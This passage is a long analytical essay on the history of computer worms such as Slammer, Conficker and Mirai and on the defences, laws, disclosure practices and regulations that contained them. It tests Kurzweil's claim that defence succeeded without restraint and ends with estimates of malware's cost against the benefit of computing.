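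Slammer did no deliberate damage to the machines it infected. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed the worm, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. This didn't happen because the worm's author didn't write it to, not because any defence prevented it.

Slammer also complicates Kurzweil's argument that open knowledge favours the defence. The researcher who found the flaw reported it, and Microsoft had a patch ready before the public heard of it. This openness gave defenders six months to install the patch before the worm appeared, but the owners of at least 75,000 machines had not done so. Openness also helped the worm's author, who borrowed much of the code from a published exploit and so avoided most of the difficult work.

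### How fast would a defence have to be?

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated automatic systems that block a worm's traffic, and set aside patching, which takes days. Their basic worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each copy trying to infect ten addresses a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95 percent of runs, the worm infected no more than 1 percent of those machines in 24 hours.

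One method was blacklisting, in which every machine ignores traffic from addresses known to be infected. It worked only if the system reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. This limit follows from the epidemic threshold, because a copy of the worm making ten attempts a second finds a vulnerable machine about once every 20 minutes, and the system has to block it before then. The same calculation gives about 14 seconds for Slammer.

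The other method, content filtering, drops any packet that contains the worm's signature. It could start as late as two hours after the outbreak, because one captured copy is enough to block all the others, provided the worm does not change its code as it spreads. But for a worm that made 1,000 attempts a second, filtering had to start within two minutes. The limit for Slammer would have been roughly similar, since it tried addresses about four times as fast but had only about a fifth as many machines to find.

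These limits assume that every machine takes part and learns of the worm immediately. Moore and colleagues also simulated more realistic arrangements, using a map of the internet's separate networks. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filters inside the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through those providers.

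Even so, the 100 largest providers together could not keep infection by a worm ten times as fast as Code Red below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted. Their filters covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but the worm could still spread through the rest.

In August 2002, five months before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues forecast very fast worms. They pointed out that a worm that picks targets at random spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so machines. At Code Red's doubling time, this stage takes about eight of the eleven hours the worm needs to grow from one machine to 359,000. An attacker could largely skip this stage by listing 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets in advance. Each time the worm infected a machine, it would pass half of its remaining list to the new copy.

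Staniford and colleagues estimated that if the copies also coordinated their search of the remaining addresses, the worm could infect most vulnerable machines within a few minutes to an hour. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. A "flash worm" that started with a list of every target might need only tens of seconds. They also described slow worms that would hide in normal traffic and might compromise 10 million machines. They wanted a national or international body for computer epidemics, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control.

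The prediction about speed was right. Slammer nearly matched it without a target list, using a simple program whose random number generator had two mistakes. The Witty worm of March 2004 was more destructive. It began spreading a day or so after the public learned of the flaw it used, infected about 12,000 machines, and gradually overwrote their disks.

Nobody built an internet-wide quarantine system like the one Moore and colleagues had simulated. Mass worms still became rarer after about 2004, so an internet-wide reaction within two minutes cannot explain the decline.

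### Why mass worms became rarer

Other large worms followed Slammer, including Blaster in August 2003 (which another worm, Welchia, was written to remove) and Sasser in the spring of 2004. After that, such outbreaks became much less common. Defenders had meanwhile made several changes that did not depend on spotting a new worm quickly. Each reduced N, the number of machines a worm can both reach and take over.

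The most direct of these was the default firewall, which blocks incoming connections that the user's machine did not request. Windows XP had included a firewall from the start, but it was off by default. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned it on for everyone who installed it. A firewall can protect a machine from a worm that uses a flaw defenders have not yet discovered, which neither a patch nor a signature can do. It also helps people who, like many of Code Red's victims, do not know what software they are running.

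Home routers had much the same effect. A router lets several machines share one internet address, and it normally drops unrequested packets because it has no record of which machine they are for. People mostly bought routers to share a connection, so some of this protection was accidental, like the decline of file viruses in the 1990s.

Automatic updates addressed the slow patching that the Code Red survey had measured. Most machines infected in that outbreak took 16 days to get the patch, and thousands still did not have it after six weeks. Service Pack 2 prompted users to let Windows install patches automatically. This works well against a worm like Slammer, which appeared months after the patch, but would have been little help against Witty.

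Memory protections made the flaws harder to exploit. Code Red and Slammer both relied on a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can use this to make the program run instructions hidden in the data. Service Pack 2 introduced a feature that, on suitable processors, marks areas of memory as data and stops the processor from running anything stored there. Later versions of Windows also placed programs at unpredictable locations in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Skilled attackers found ways round both protections, but a worm needs an exploit that works on thousands of different machines without anyone adjusting it.

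Microsoft also changed how it wrote software. *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay by the security specialist Daniel Geer, credits the company with taking "a significant breather from new deployment" to repair what it already had. The essay also gives a rival explanation for the decline in mass worms. Geer thinks the main attackers changed around 2006 from "misanthropes and braggarts to professionals". Braggarts want people to notice a worm, but criminals who rent out hijacked machines or steal passwords lose money when a worm clogs the network and alerts the owners. If this shift explains most of the decline, mass worms became rarer because attackers had turned to more profitable crimes, and the harm may have continued less visibly.

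The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The return of Code Red in August 2001 showed that a worm spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable. We also know from how firewalls and routers work that they stop a worm like Slammer from reaching the machines behind them. How much each measure contributed to the decline is conjecture, because the measures all came into wide use within a few years of one another and of the change that Geer describes. Geer gives no measurements of that change.

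### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released an emergency patch for the flaw it exploited. By then firewalls were on by default and many machines updated themselves, but the worm still infected millions. Many of the infected machines were in company networks, where machines accept connections from one another, and later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords.

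Conficker also fits Geer's description of professional attackers. Infected machines checked a list of web addresses for instructions, and the worm did not flood the internet as Slammer had. It calculated a new list each day, with 250 addresses in the early versions. Anyone who registered one of those addresses in time could try to send commands to the machines.

The defenders worked out how the worm calculated the addresses and began registering them first. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet domain names formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009. The worm's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national and other domains, and the group persuaded registries around the world to block or reserve them. The creators still got some updates through by letting infected machines pass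 them directly to each other, but the large attack many people feared never came.

This joint response was impressive, but it took months, and it cut the attackers off from most of the infected machines without cleaning them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured the clean-up using records of machines that were still contacting the defenders' addresses. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect on the pace of the clean-up, which even seemed slower than the replacement of machines running Windows XP.

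### The monoculture dispute

Code Red, Slammer and Conficker all attacked Microsoft software, and critics argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself the danger. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed about this in 2002. The best-known statement of the critics' case is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft's market power published it, but said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

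Geer and colleagues compared Windows to a single crop planted everywhere. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating systems and similar software sold in the United States in 2002. When nearly all machines share the same flaws, an attack that works on one works on the rest and can cascade through them. Spare machines protect well against random breakdowns, but the same attack disables the spares too. Geer and colleagues proposed diversity as the remedy, and wanted governments to use their own purchasing and regulation to reduce dependence on one supplier.

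Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he said three years later that the risks had not changed, but he felt "total vindication" when he looked at where Microsoft was heading.

If Slammer's 75,000 victims had been divided equally among five unrelated database programs, a worm that attacked one of the programs would have had 15,000 targets and, by the growth formula, a doubling time of about 42 seconds. Ignoring congestion, it would have infected them all in about ten minutes. This diversity would have reduced the damage by four-fifths, but it would not have given people time to respond. Moore and colleagues similarly noted that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, so less popular software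 was no longer safe from worms.

Diversity also has drawbacks. Five programs need five teams to maintain them, and a determined attacker can combine several exploits in one worm, as Nimda's author did. The monoculture also helped the defence in one respect, because Microsoft could change the default settings on a large share of the world's PCs with a single Windows update.

Mass worms became rarer while Windows remained dominant on PCs, so the decline did not require greater diversity among PCs. But the argument by Geer and colleagues was mainly about rare, very large failures, and a few quiet years provide little evidence about those. In *A Rubicon*, Geer adds that long gaps between disasters make people assume they are safe, so they come to depend on computers more. WannaCry and NotPetya are reasons to take the concern seriously. Both spread across the world in 2017 through another Windows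 flaw, which Microsoft had patched months earlier.

### Fast reaction or slow hardening?

Hardening did more than fast reaction to limit these worms. The quick responses to Code Red and Slammer restored service and produced useful analysis, but they came too late to prevent most of the infections. The response to Conficker prevented harm, but only because its creators needed to communicate with the machines they had infected. Firewalls, routers and memory protections were already in place when a new worm appeared and did not depend on anyone recognising it.

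Kurzweil can still claim much of this as support for his argument. He counted patches as part of the immune system, and hardening is a technological defence that developed without any overall plan. But the image of an immune system that responds "within hours, or days" describes the less effective part of the defence. The measures that prevented infections were in place beforehand, like vaccination before an epidemic, and Code Red and Slammer showed that many people do not install a patch even when it is free and available.

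The defence learned from its failures, but it took years. Microsoft changed its defaults after several worms had exposed flaws in the old ones, so the changes protected people only from later worms. A society can learn this way only if it survives the early outbreaks in good condition. With Slammer, that depended partly on an unknown author's decision not to erase 75,000 hard drives.

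## Was it defence without restraint?

Nobody knows whether Slammer's author spared the victims' hard drives out of conscience, indifference or fear of prison. Fear of prison would matter to Kurzweil's argument, because his third premise is that society contained computer viruses without restraining computing. He told Congress in 2003 that this success came in an unregulated industry.

He was right in the broad sense that no country gave up networked computers or banned research on self-replicating programs. But legislatures, researchers and software companies did restrict particular acts, such as releasing a virus, publishing an exploit, running unapproved software and selling insecure products. These were restraints because they took an option away or threatened to punish people who used it, whereas a scanner or a patch leaves lawful users free to do what they did before.

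### Criminal law

The United States had a law against computer break-ins before it had much of a virus problem. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's decision in the Morris worm case, Congress passed the first federal computer crime statute in 1984 and the provision used to convict Morris in 1986, as part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That provision covered anyone who intentionally entered certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $1,000 by doing so.

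Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he meant to cause damage. There was some evidence that he didn't. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and he designed the worm to check each machine for an existing copy and skip those that had one. But administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often machines would be checked. A machine that reported a copy 70 times would collect about ten extra copies. When he saw the result, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, which the clogged network delayed until it was too late.

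The court held that prosecutors had to prove intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the damage. This reading suits self-replicating programs, because the people who write them often can't predict what the programs will do once released. The sentence was mild: three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

David Smith, who created the Melissa virus, went to prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002), police arrested him six days after the virus appeared, following a tip from America Online. He admitted causing more than $80 million in damage. The sentencing guidelines suggested 46 to 57 months, but the judge reduced the term to 20 months because Smith had helped with other investigations. According to The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for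 20 months*, the judge thought prison was necessary to deter others.

ILOVEYOU appeared 13 months after Smith's arrest and used a similar method. Investigators traced it to an apartment in Manila and suspected Onel de Guzman, a computer science student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that steals internet passwords. But the Philippines had no computer crime law. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reports that investigators spent more than a month looking for a law that applied, then charged him with theft and with violating a law on credit card fraud, charges that prosecutors later dropped.

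A suitable bill had been before the Philippine Congress for four years, and Cutler (2000) reported that it had stalled partly because legislators did not understand it. It passed a month after the outbreak. The new law punishes hacking and introducing viruses, with a fine of at least 100,000 pesos according to a paper from UNAFEI, a United Nations crime-prevention institute. It could not apply to earlier acts, and nobody ever stood trial for the outbreak. Some twenty years later, de Guzman admitted in BBC News' *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* that he had written the worm. He said he wanted passwords because he couldn't afford to get online, and had not expected the worm to reach Europe or America.

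A worm crosses borders, so one country without a law can undo the effect of laws elsewhere. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) was meant to close such gaps. It obliges member states to punish unauthorised access, damage to data and serious interference with computer systems. It also covers making and distributing tools for these crimes, but it exempts tools for authorised testing, and states can opt out of all of that article except the part on trade in stolen passwords and access codes. A state can therefore join the treaty without banning the making of malware, though it must punish its use.

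Some countries do punish people for creating viruses. Japan made this a crime under its Penal Code in 2011, over objections from privacy and free-speech advocates. In the version published by Japanese Law Translation, anyone who creates or provides a virus "without legitimate grounds", for use on another person's computer, faces up to three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. Acquiring or storing one for that purpose carries up to two years. This is fine-grained relinquishment with criminal penalties, but it is hard to limit to the software it targets. Japanese prosecutors charged a web designer whose site mined cryptocurrency on visitors' machines, and the country's Supreme Court acquitted him only in 2022. When Germany outlawed hacking tools in 2007, some researchers took theirs offline, until the Constitutional Court explained in 2009 that the law did not cover tools with legitimate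 uses.

### Does prosecution deter?

Direct evidence about virus writers is thin and mostly discouraging. Ford (2004) studied them for a decade, publishing under the name Sarah Gordon, and concluded in *Changing the Way the World Thinks about Computer Security* that laws have "limited effect on virus writing". Her article in Virus Bulletin (1999) gives one reason why arrests can look more effective than they are. Many virus writers were otherwise normal young people whom she expected to "age out" of the habit, so those who stopped may not have been deterred by the law.

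Better measurements exist for a related crime, the renting out of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it fails. The websites that offer these attacks are called "booters". Booters don't replicate as viruses do, but their customers resemble the virus writers of the 1990s in that many are teenagers and many wrongly think what they do is legal. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) searched the main domain registries by keyword and found that many other booters remained.

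A larger campaign began four years later. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied it using records of tens of millions of attacks and data on traffic to the seized sites. Police seized 49 domains in the first wave, but more than half of the sites returned under new addresses, after a median of one day. The revived sites lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent. A second wave in May 2023 had little effect. Vu and colleagues concluded that the reduction in attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

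Warnings worked fairly well for the money spent on them. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that using them was a crime. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. This suggests that casual offenders respond to learning that an act is illegal but need repeated reminders.

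Even strong deterrence would do less against replicators than against ordinary crime. A 30 percent fall in the number of people who order booter attacks means roughly 30 percent fewer attacks, but a worm needs only one author to start an outbreak. Suppose that ten people a year would release a destructive worm and that fear of prison stops nine of them. If the remaining releases come at random, at an average of one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Over five years it is above 99 percent. In this example, deterrence makes outbreaks much rarer and gives defenders time to repair their systems between outbreaks, but it does not eliminate them.

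So criminal law was a real restraint throughout the period Kurzweil described, but it probably explains little of the containment. It did establish that releasing a virus is a crime and not a prank, and it stopped a few virus writers. Fear of arrest may also have kept some capable people from trying, but nobody has measured that effect.

### Withholding the details of a flaw

Restraint on information was mostly voluntary, and security researchers argued about it for years. Under full disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability publishes all the details, sometimes with working exploit code. The mailing list Bugtraq, founded in 1993, became the main outlet for these disclosures. Supporters of full disclosure complained that software companies failed to act on private reports, which left customers exposed to anyone who found the same flaw independently.

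After the Code Red and Nimda worms, Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, criticised the practice of publishing exploit code in an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He pointed out that the worms of that year used flaws for which researchers had published such code, and argued that people could learn to protect themselves without instructions for the attack. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and others replied that companies fixed flaws mainly because publicity forced them to.

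Both sides of the disclosure debate had evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Critics of disclosure could point to the Slammer worm, whose author worked from a published exploit. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw and written that exploit, later publicly questioned whether releasing such code did enough good to justify it.

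Most of the profession accepted a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and sets a deadline, after which the details become public whether or not there is a patch. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, has generally used 90 days since 2014. The delay protects users while the manufacturer works on a patch, and the deadline keeps up the pressure that Schneier wanted.

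This arrangement gives less protection than it appears to, because a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in 2008 that software could compare a program before and after a patch and derive a working exploit, within minutes for the examples they tried. The flaw stays secret only until the patch comes out, and after that protection depends on how fast people install it. Slammer's victims had had six months to install the patch. Coordinated disclosure became much more effective once automatic updates had shortened the delay between a patch's release and its installation.

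Secrecy did harm defence, in the way Kurzweil feared, when the US National Security Agency withheld the flaw behind WannaCry from Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw for its own use for years, and seems to have alerted Microsoft only after losing control of its exploit. Microsoft released the patch in March 2017, unknown people published the exploit in April, and WannaCry followed in May.

The history supports a narrower version of Kurzweil's claim that open knowledge made the defence possible. Defenders need the knowledge, and they need it first, but they don't need everyone to have it at once. Coordinated disclosure limits when people publish and leaves them free to investigate, whereas Joy proposed to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself. (Similar reasoning lies behind limits on access to AI models with strong hacking skills, and behind proposals to hold back some biological data.)

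The profession also had a taboo on writing viruses at all. When the University of Calgary announced in 2003 that students in one course would write them in a sealed laboratory, several antivirus companies objected, and some said they would not hire the graduates. The course went ahead. The taboo may have kept some talented programmers from writing viruses, but it did not stop the people who wrote the worms.

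### Restricting what may run

The most effective restraints were the ones software companies imposed on their own customers, sometimes by removing a risky feature. In June 2000, a month after ILOVEYOU, Microsoft released an update for Outlook that blocked attachments able to run as programs and asked permission before another program could use the address book. The update stopped the method that Melissa and ILOVEYOU had both used to spread, but it also annoyed people who had good reasons to e-mail programs to each other.

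AutoRun, which started programs automatically from a newly inserted disk or USB stick, had helped Conficker spread. Microsoft switched it off for USB sticks in Windows 7 and extended the change to older versions in February 2011. Microsoft reported that, within months, infections by malware that used AutoRun had fallen by more than half on those older versions. Microsoft took much longer to restrict macros, the small programs inside Office documents that Melissa used. It began blocking them by default in files from the internet only in 2022, because many businesses depended on them. The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, though many attackers turned to other file types.

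Code signing is more general. A developer runs a program through a function that produces a short fingerprint of its contents, then encodes the fingerprint with a private key. The user's device checks the result with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one byte of the program has changed. A virus in the strict sense can hardly spread on a device that runs only software with a valid signature from an approved source, because attaching itself to a program breaks that program's signature.

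Since the App Store opened in 2008, ordinary iPhone users have been able to install only software that Apple has approved and signed, and Apple can withdraw its approval later. Android phones let users install software from outside Google's store after a warning. Google reported that in 2018 it found harmful apps on 0.08 percent of devices that used only its store and on 0.68 percent of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. Both rates are low, and the eightfold difference probably overstates the store's effect, because people who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks in general and Google has an interest in the comparison.

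A signature proves who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is harmless. In 2015 attackers circulated a doctored copy of Apple's development software in China, which added malicious code to every app built with it. Apple approved and signed dozens of these apps.

### Zittrain's warning

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, thought this kind of security would mean giving up too much. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), he called the PC and the internet "generative", meaning that anyone could build new things on them without asking permission, including things their makers never imagined. The web browser and free internet telephone calls came about this way. But a machine that runs any code from anyone will also run malware. Zittrain expected that as malware got worse, frightened users would give up open machines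 for "tethered appliances", devices whose manufacturer decides what they can do and can change this remotely after the sale.

His objection concerned both innovation and power. A manufacturer that can remotely alter every device can also do so on a government's orders. Zittrain cited a patent case between TiVo and EchoStar, in which an American court ordered EchoStar to disable video recorders already in customers' homes. A better example came in 2017, when Apple removed apps for evading censorship from its Chinese store at the Chinese government's demand.

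If Zittrain is right, the defence in Kurzweil's test case changed computing, because it involved giving up some of the openness that had made computers so useful. The natural reply is that a locked phone is itself a good defence. It is a product of technology, and billions of people chose it without any government ordering it. Innovation also continued, since developers have published millions of apps, and anyone who wants an open machine can still buy a PC.

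This control is best described as restraint, however, because it works by forbidding. It closely resembles Merkle's broadcast architecture, which Kurzweil recommended, because in both cases a device depends on a central authority for the code it may run. The most successful protection yet found for consumer computing is thus a form of the restraint Kurzweil wanted for nanobots, and its drawback, as Zittrain described, is that it gives whoever runs the centre a great deal of power.

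Some restrictions on installing apps are still loosening while others are tightening. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival app stores in the EU since March 2024, despite Apple's objections on security grounds. Google announced in August 2025 that certified Android phones would eventually block apps from developers who had not verified their identity, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. After criticism, it promised to let experienced users bypass the block.

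### Regulation arrives

Kurzweil's remark about an unregulated industry fairly described most software in 2003. Courts put little pressure on developers either. Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, found that American courts had uniformly refused to hold software developers to the kind of professional standard of care they apply to doctors and lawyers, and that legal scholars still disagreed about what counts as reasonable care in programming.

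But the remark was never true of the uses Kurzweil mentioned to illustrate the danger. In the United States, aviation regulators certify the software that lands aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews software in medical devices. Such oversight can fail badly, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, Choi's opening example. The plane's flight control software sent two new aircraft into fatal dives after Boeing had, by its own account, complied with the certification process. Still, even if hospitals and aircraft show that the software immune system succeeded, they don't show that it could have done so without regulators.

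The European Union has extended regulation to almost all products that contain software. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, apart from products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must ship products with secure default settings. They must also provide security updates for as long as a product is likely to be in use, normally at least five years, and run a process for coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

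The reporting duties start sooner, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. There is almost no experience with these duties yet.

Britain has a narrower law. Since April 2024 it has banned universal default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices and required manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates and mostly leaves out ordinary computers. The United States has no comparable general law. A national commission proposed in 2020 to make companies liable for attacks that exploit known, unpatched flaws in their products,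 and the White House took up the idea of liability in 2023, but Congress did not enact it. From 2022 federal agencies had to get their software suppliers to state that they followed secure practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency.

The unregulated model did fail for cheap connected devices. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of user name and password. The danger was already known, since the Morris worm had guessed passwords in 1988. But owners rarely noticed, because their devices kept working while they attacked others. Buyers had no reason to pay for better security and manufacturers had no reason to supply it, and more time would not have changed that.

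The makers of the main operating systems, by contrast, did not wait for regulation. Microsoft, Apple and Google adopted automatic updates, safer defaults and coordinated disclosure long before any law required them to, and the Cyber Resilience Act largely makes those practices mandatory for other manufacturers. The stronger reason to regulate the main operating systems is that hospitals, power grids and payments now depend on them, so a failure that society could tolerate in 1995 might now be a disaster.

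The Act also partly addresses Kurzweil's worry about rules that slow defenders down. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, and an ordinary security patch does not need new approval.

### Defence with fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil's stronger statements depend on a version of the third premise that is false. Computing had restraints from early on, and some of them contributed a good deal to its security. The record supports something close to the policy he set out in 2000, which combined defence with fine-grained relinquishment. It provides no evidence for Joy's remedy, because no government tried to limit the study of self-replicating code in general.

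Some restraints were much more useful than others. Criminal law had to deter every potential worm author in the world, and it repeatedly failed. Coordinated disclosure required the cooperation of a few thousand researchers, most of whom wanted to help. The limits on attachments, AutoRun and unsigned code didn't depend on attackers' cooperation, because a handful of companies controlled the systems on which nearly all the malware ran and could remove a dangerous option from hundreds of millions of machines by changing a default. There is no comparable point of control in a field where anyone can build a replicator from scratch and release it into an environment that nobody administers.

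## How large is the harm from malware, measured against the benefit of computing?

Kurzweil's second premise is that the damage stayed small. In 2000 he put it at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computing, and his 2006 wording implies roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The data are still poor, but the percentage depends mostly on what counts as damage. Worms alone probably cost about 0.02 percent of the benefit in an average recent year. A middle estimate is nearly 2 percent for all attacks on organisations' computers, and between 4 and 5 percent for all online crime plus the cost of defence.

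### What counts as damage

A count of only viruses and worms is closest to what Kurzweil claimed in 2000, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to defence, such as the shift to professional crime that Geer described. A company that loses its files to an intruder with a stolen password is no better off than one that loses them to a worm, yet the count would include only the loss to the worm.

A wider count includes all malware and the break-ins that go with it. This seems the fairest test of the "immune system" Kurzweil describes, since antivirus software, patches and responders are supposed to stop all of these.

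The broadest measure covers all cybercrime, most of which is fraud. Selling fake investments online usually requires no malware. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) still include fraud in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, partly because criminals commit much of it with personal data stolen in computer break-ins.

Spending on defence is also a cost of malware, because people could otherwise spend the money on something else. Anderson, Barton and colleagues separated direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 paper for the UK Ministry of Defence. They found that for some crimes defence was by far the largest of the three. One of their examples is a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing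 spam.

The team repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019). They estimated that crimes that exist only because of computers cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while payment fraud and similar offences cost tens of dollars. Defending computers against both kinds of crime also cost tens of dollars. Clayton (2020), a co-author, said in a talk that computer-only crimes cost about 10 cents per person and defence about $100.

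When spending on defence is large and losses are small, the defence may be working very well, or people may be overspending on it. Anderson and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation. They thought it would be rational to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals, especially those who run the infrastructure that other criminals use. But their figures don't show how much crime would follow if people cut back on defence, and Kurzweil's ratio has the same limitation.

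### Estimates of the harm

The best-known official figures come from complaints to the FBI, whose *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses at $20.9 billion for 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. Fraud made up about 85 percent of this. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, accounted for $32.3 million, other malware for $19.4 million and botnets for $13.9 million. Together these three categories made up about 0.3 percent of the total.

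These numbers are far too low, so they don't support Kurzweil as completely as they appear to. The FBI's ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, damaged equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims report an attack without stating a loss. A former head of the complaint centre estimated in 2016 that only 10 to 12 percent of victims reported. In 2024, the health-payments company Change Healthcare alone paid attackers $22 million, more than the FBI's ransomware total of about $12.5 million for that whole year.

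Lukosiute and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI wanted a baseline for judging how much AI might add to cybercrime. They reviewed 27 estimates and built their own from surveys, which reach victims who never report a crime. They put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and deaths.

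About $200 billion of the total is the cost to businesses and public bodies. In a British government survey, 43 percent of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16 percent of those had suffered a material consequence such as lost money or files. Their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, which they admit is a guess, and then scaled the result up to the public sector and the world in proportion to economic output. The survey had cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so adding or removing one giant company could change the average considerably.

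Individuals lose about another $200 billion. This estimate comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 a year to six kinds of cybercrime. Bank and card fraud made up $38 of that, though victims may have recovered some of it later. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that the six crimes cover 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals. Elsewhere they say the share had fallen to 14 percent by 2024, which would raise their estimate to about $440 billion. Spending on defence adds the last $100 billion, which is half of what market researchers think the world spends on cybersecurity. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that the other half pays for cleaning up after attacks and is already included in the business figure.

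British government research suggests a higher cost to businesses. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes a KPMG estimate that significant attacks cost the country £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of GDP. KPMG put the average cost at almost £195,000 per attack, which implies about 75,000 attacks a year. The survey behind the GovAI estimate implies that nearly 100,000 businesses had a material loss, so the two sources give roughly similar figures for how often attacks do damage, but KPMG's cost per attack is more than 20 times as high.

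The RAND Corporation's range for the global cost is much wider, from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, or 1.1 to 32.4 percent of GDP, according to the abstract Schneier quotes in *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*. Dreyer (2018), in *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*, describes a model that starts with the value at risk in each industry, works out the direct costs, and adds the effects on other industries. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that two of its three versions leave out the likelihood of an attack. One of these treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third, which produces the highest figure, extrapolates to whole industries from the losses in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe. RAND's figures therefore describe potential losses and are little use for estimating actual annual losses.

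### The benefit

One measure of what computing is worth is its share of GDP. The University of Denver's *Cyber Risk Extended Report* collects estimates of the internet economy that range from 1 to 8 percent of GDP, depending on the country. A 2019 United Nations trade report put the digital economy at 4.5 to 15.5 percent of world GDP, depending on the definition, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the American share at 10 percent in 2022. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so 4.5 percent is about $5 trillion and 10 percent is $11 trillion.

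GDP is an awkward measure of benefit, however. It misses most of the value of free services, and computing's share of it includes the work of people and capital that would otherwise have produced something else. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) instead asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up whole categories of online service for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for e-mail and $3,648 for digital maps. If every American adult valued these three at the median, and their value in other countries were proportional to GDP, the worldwide total would be about $30 trillion a year.

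That is a rough figure, since median answers don't strictly add up to a total and nobody in the survey really had to give up e-mail for a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later studied ten popular services in 13 countries and found they were worth only about 6 percent of GDP. This figure is lower partly because someone who loses a single service can often switch to a competitor. Neither method accounts for what would happen if all computers stopped, which would also stop hospitals, banks and food distribution.

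### The ratio

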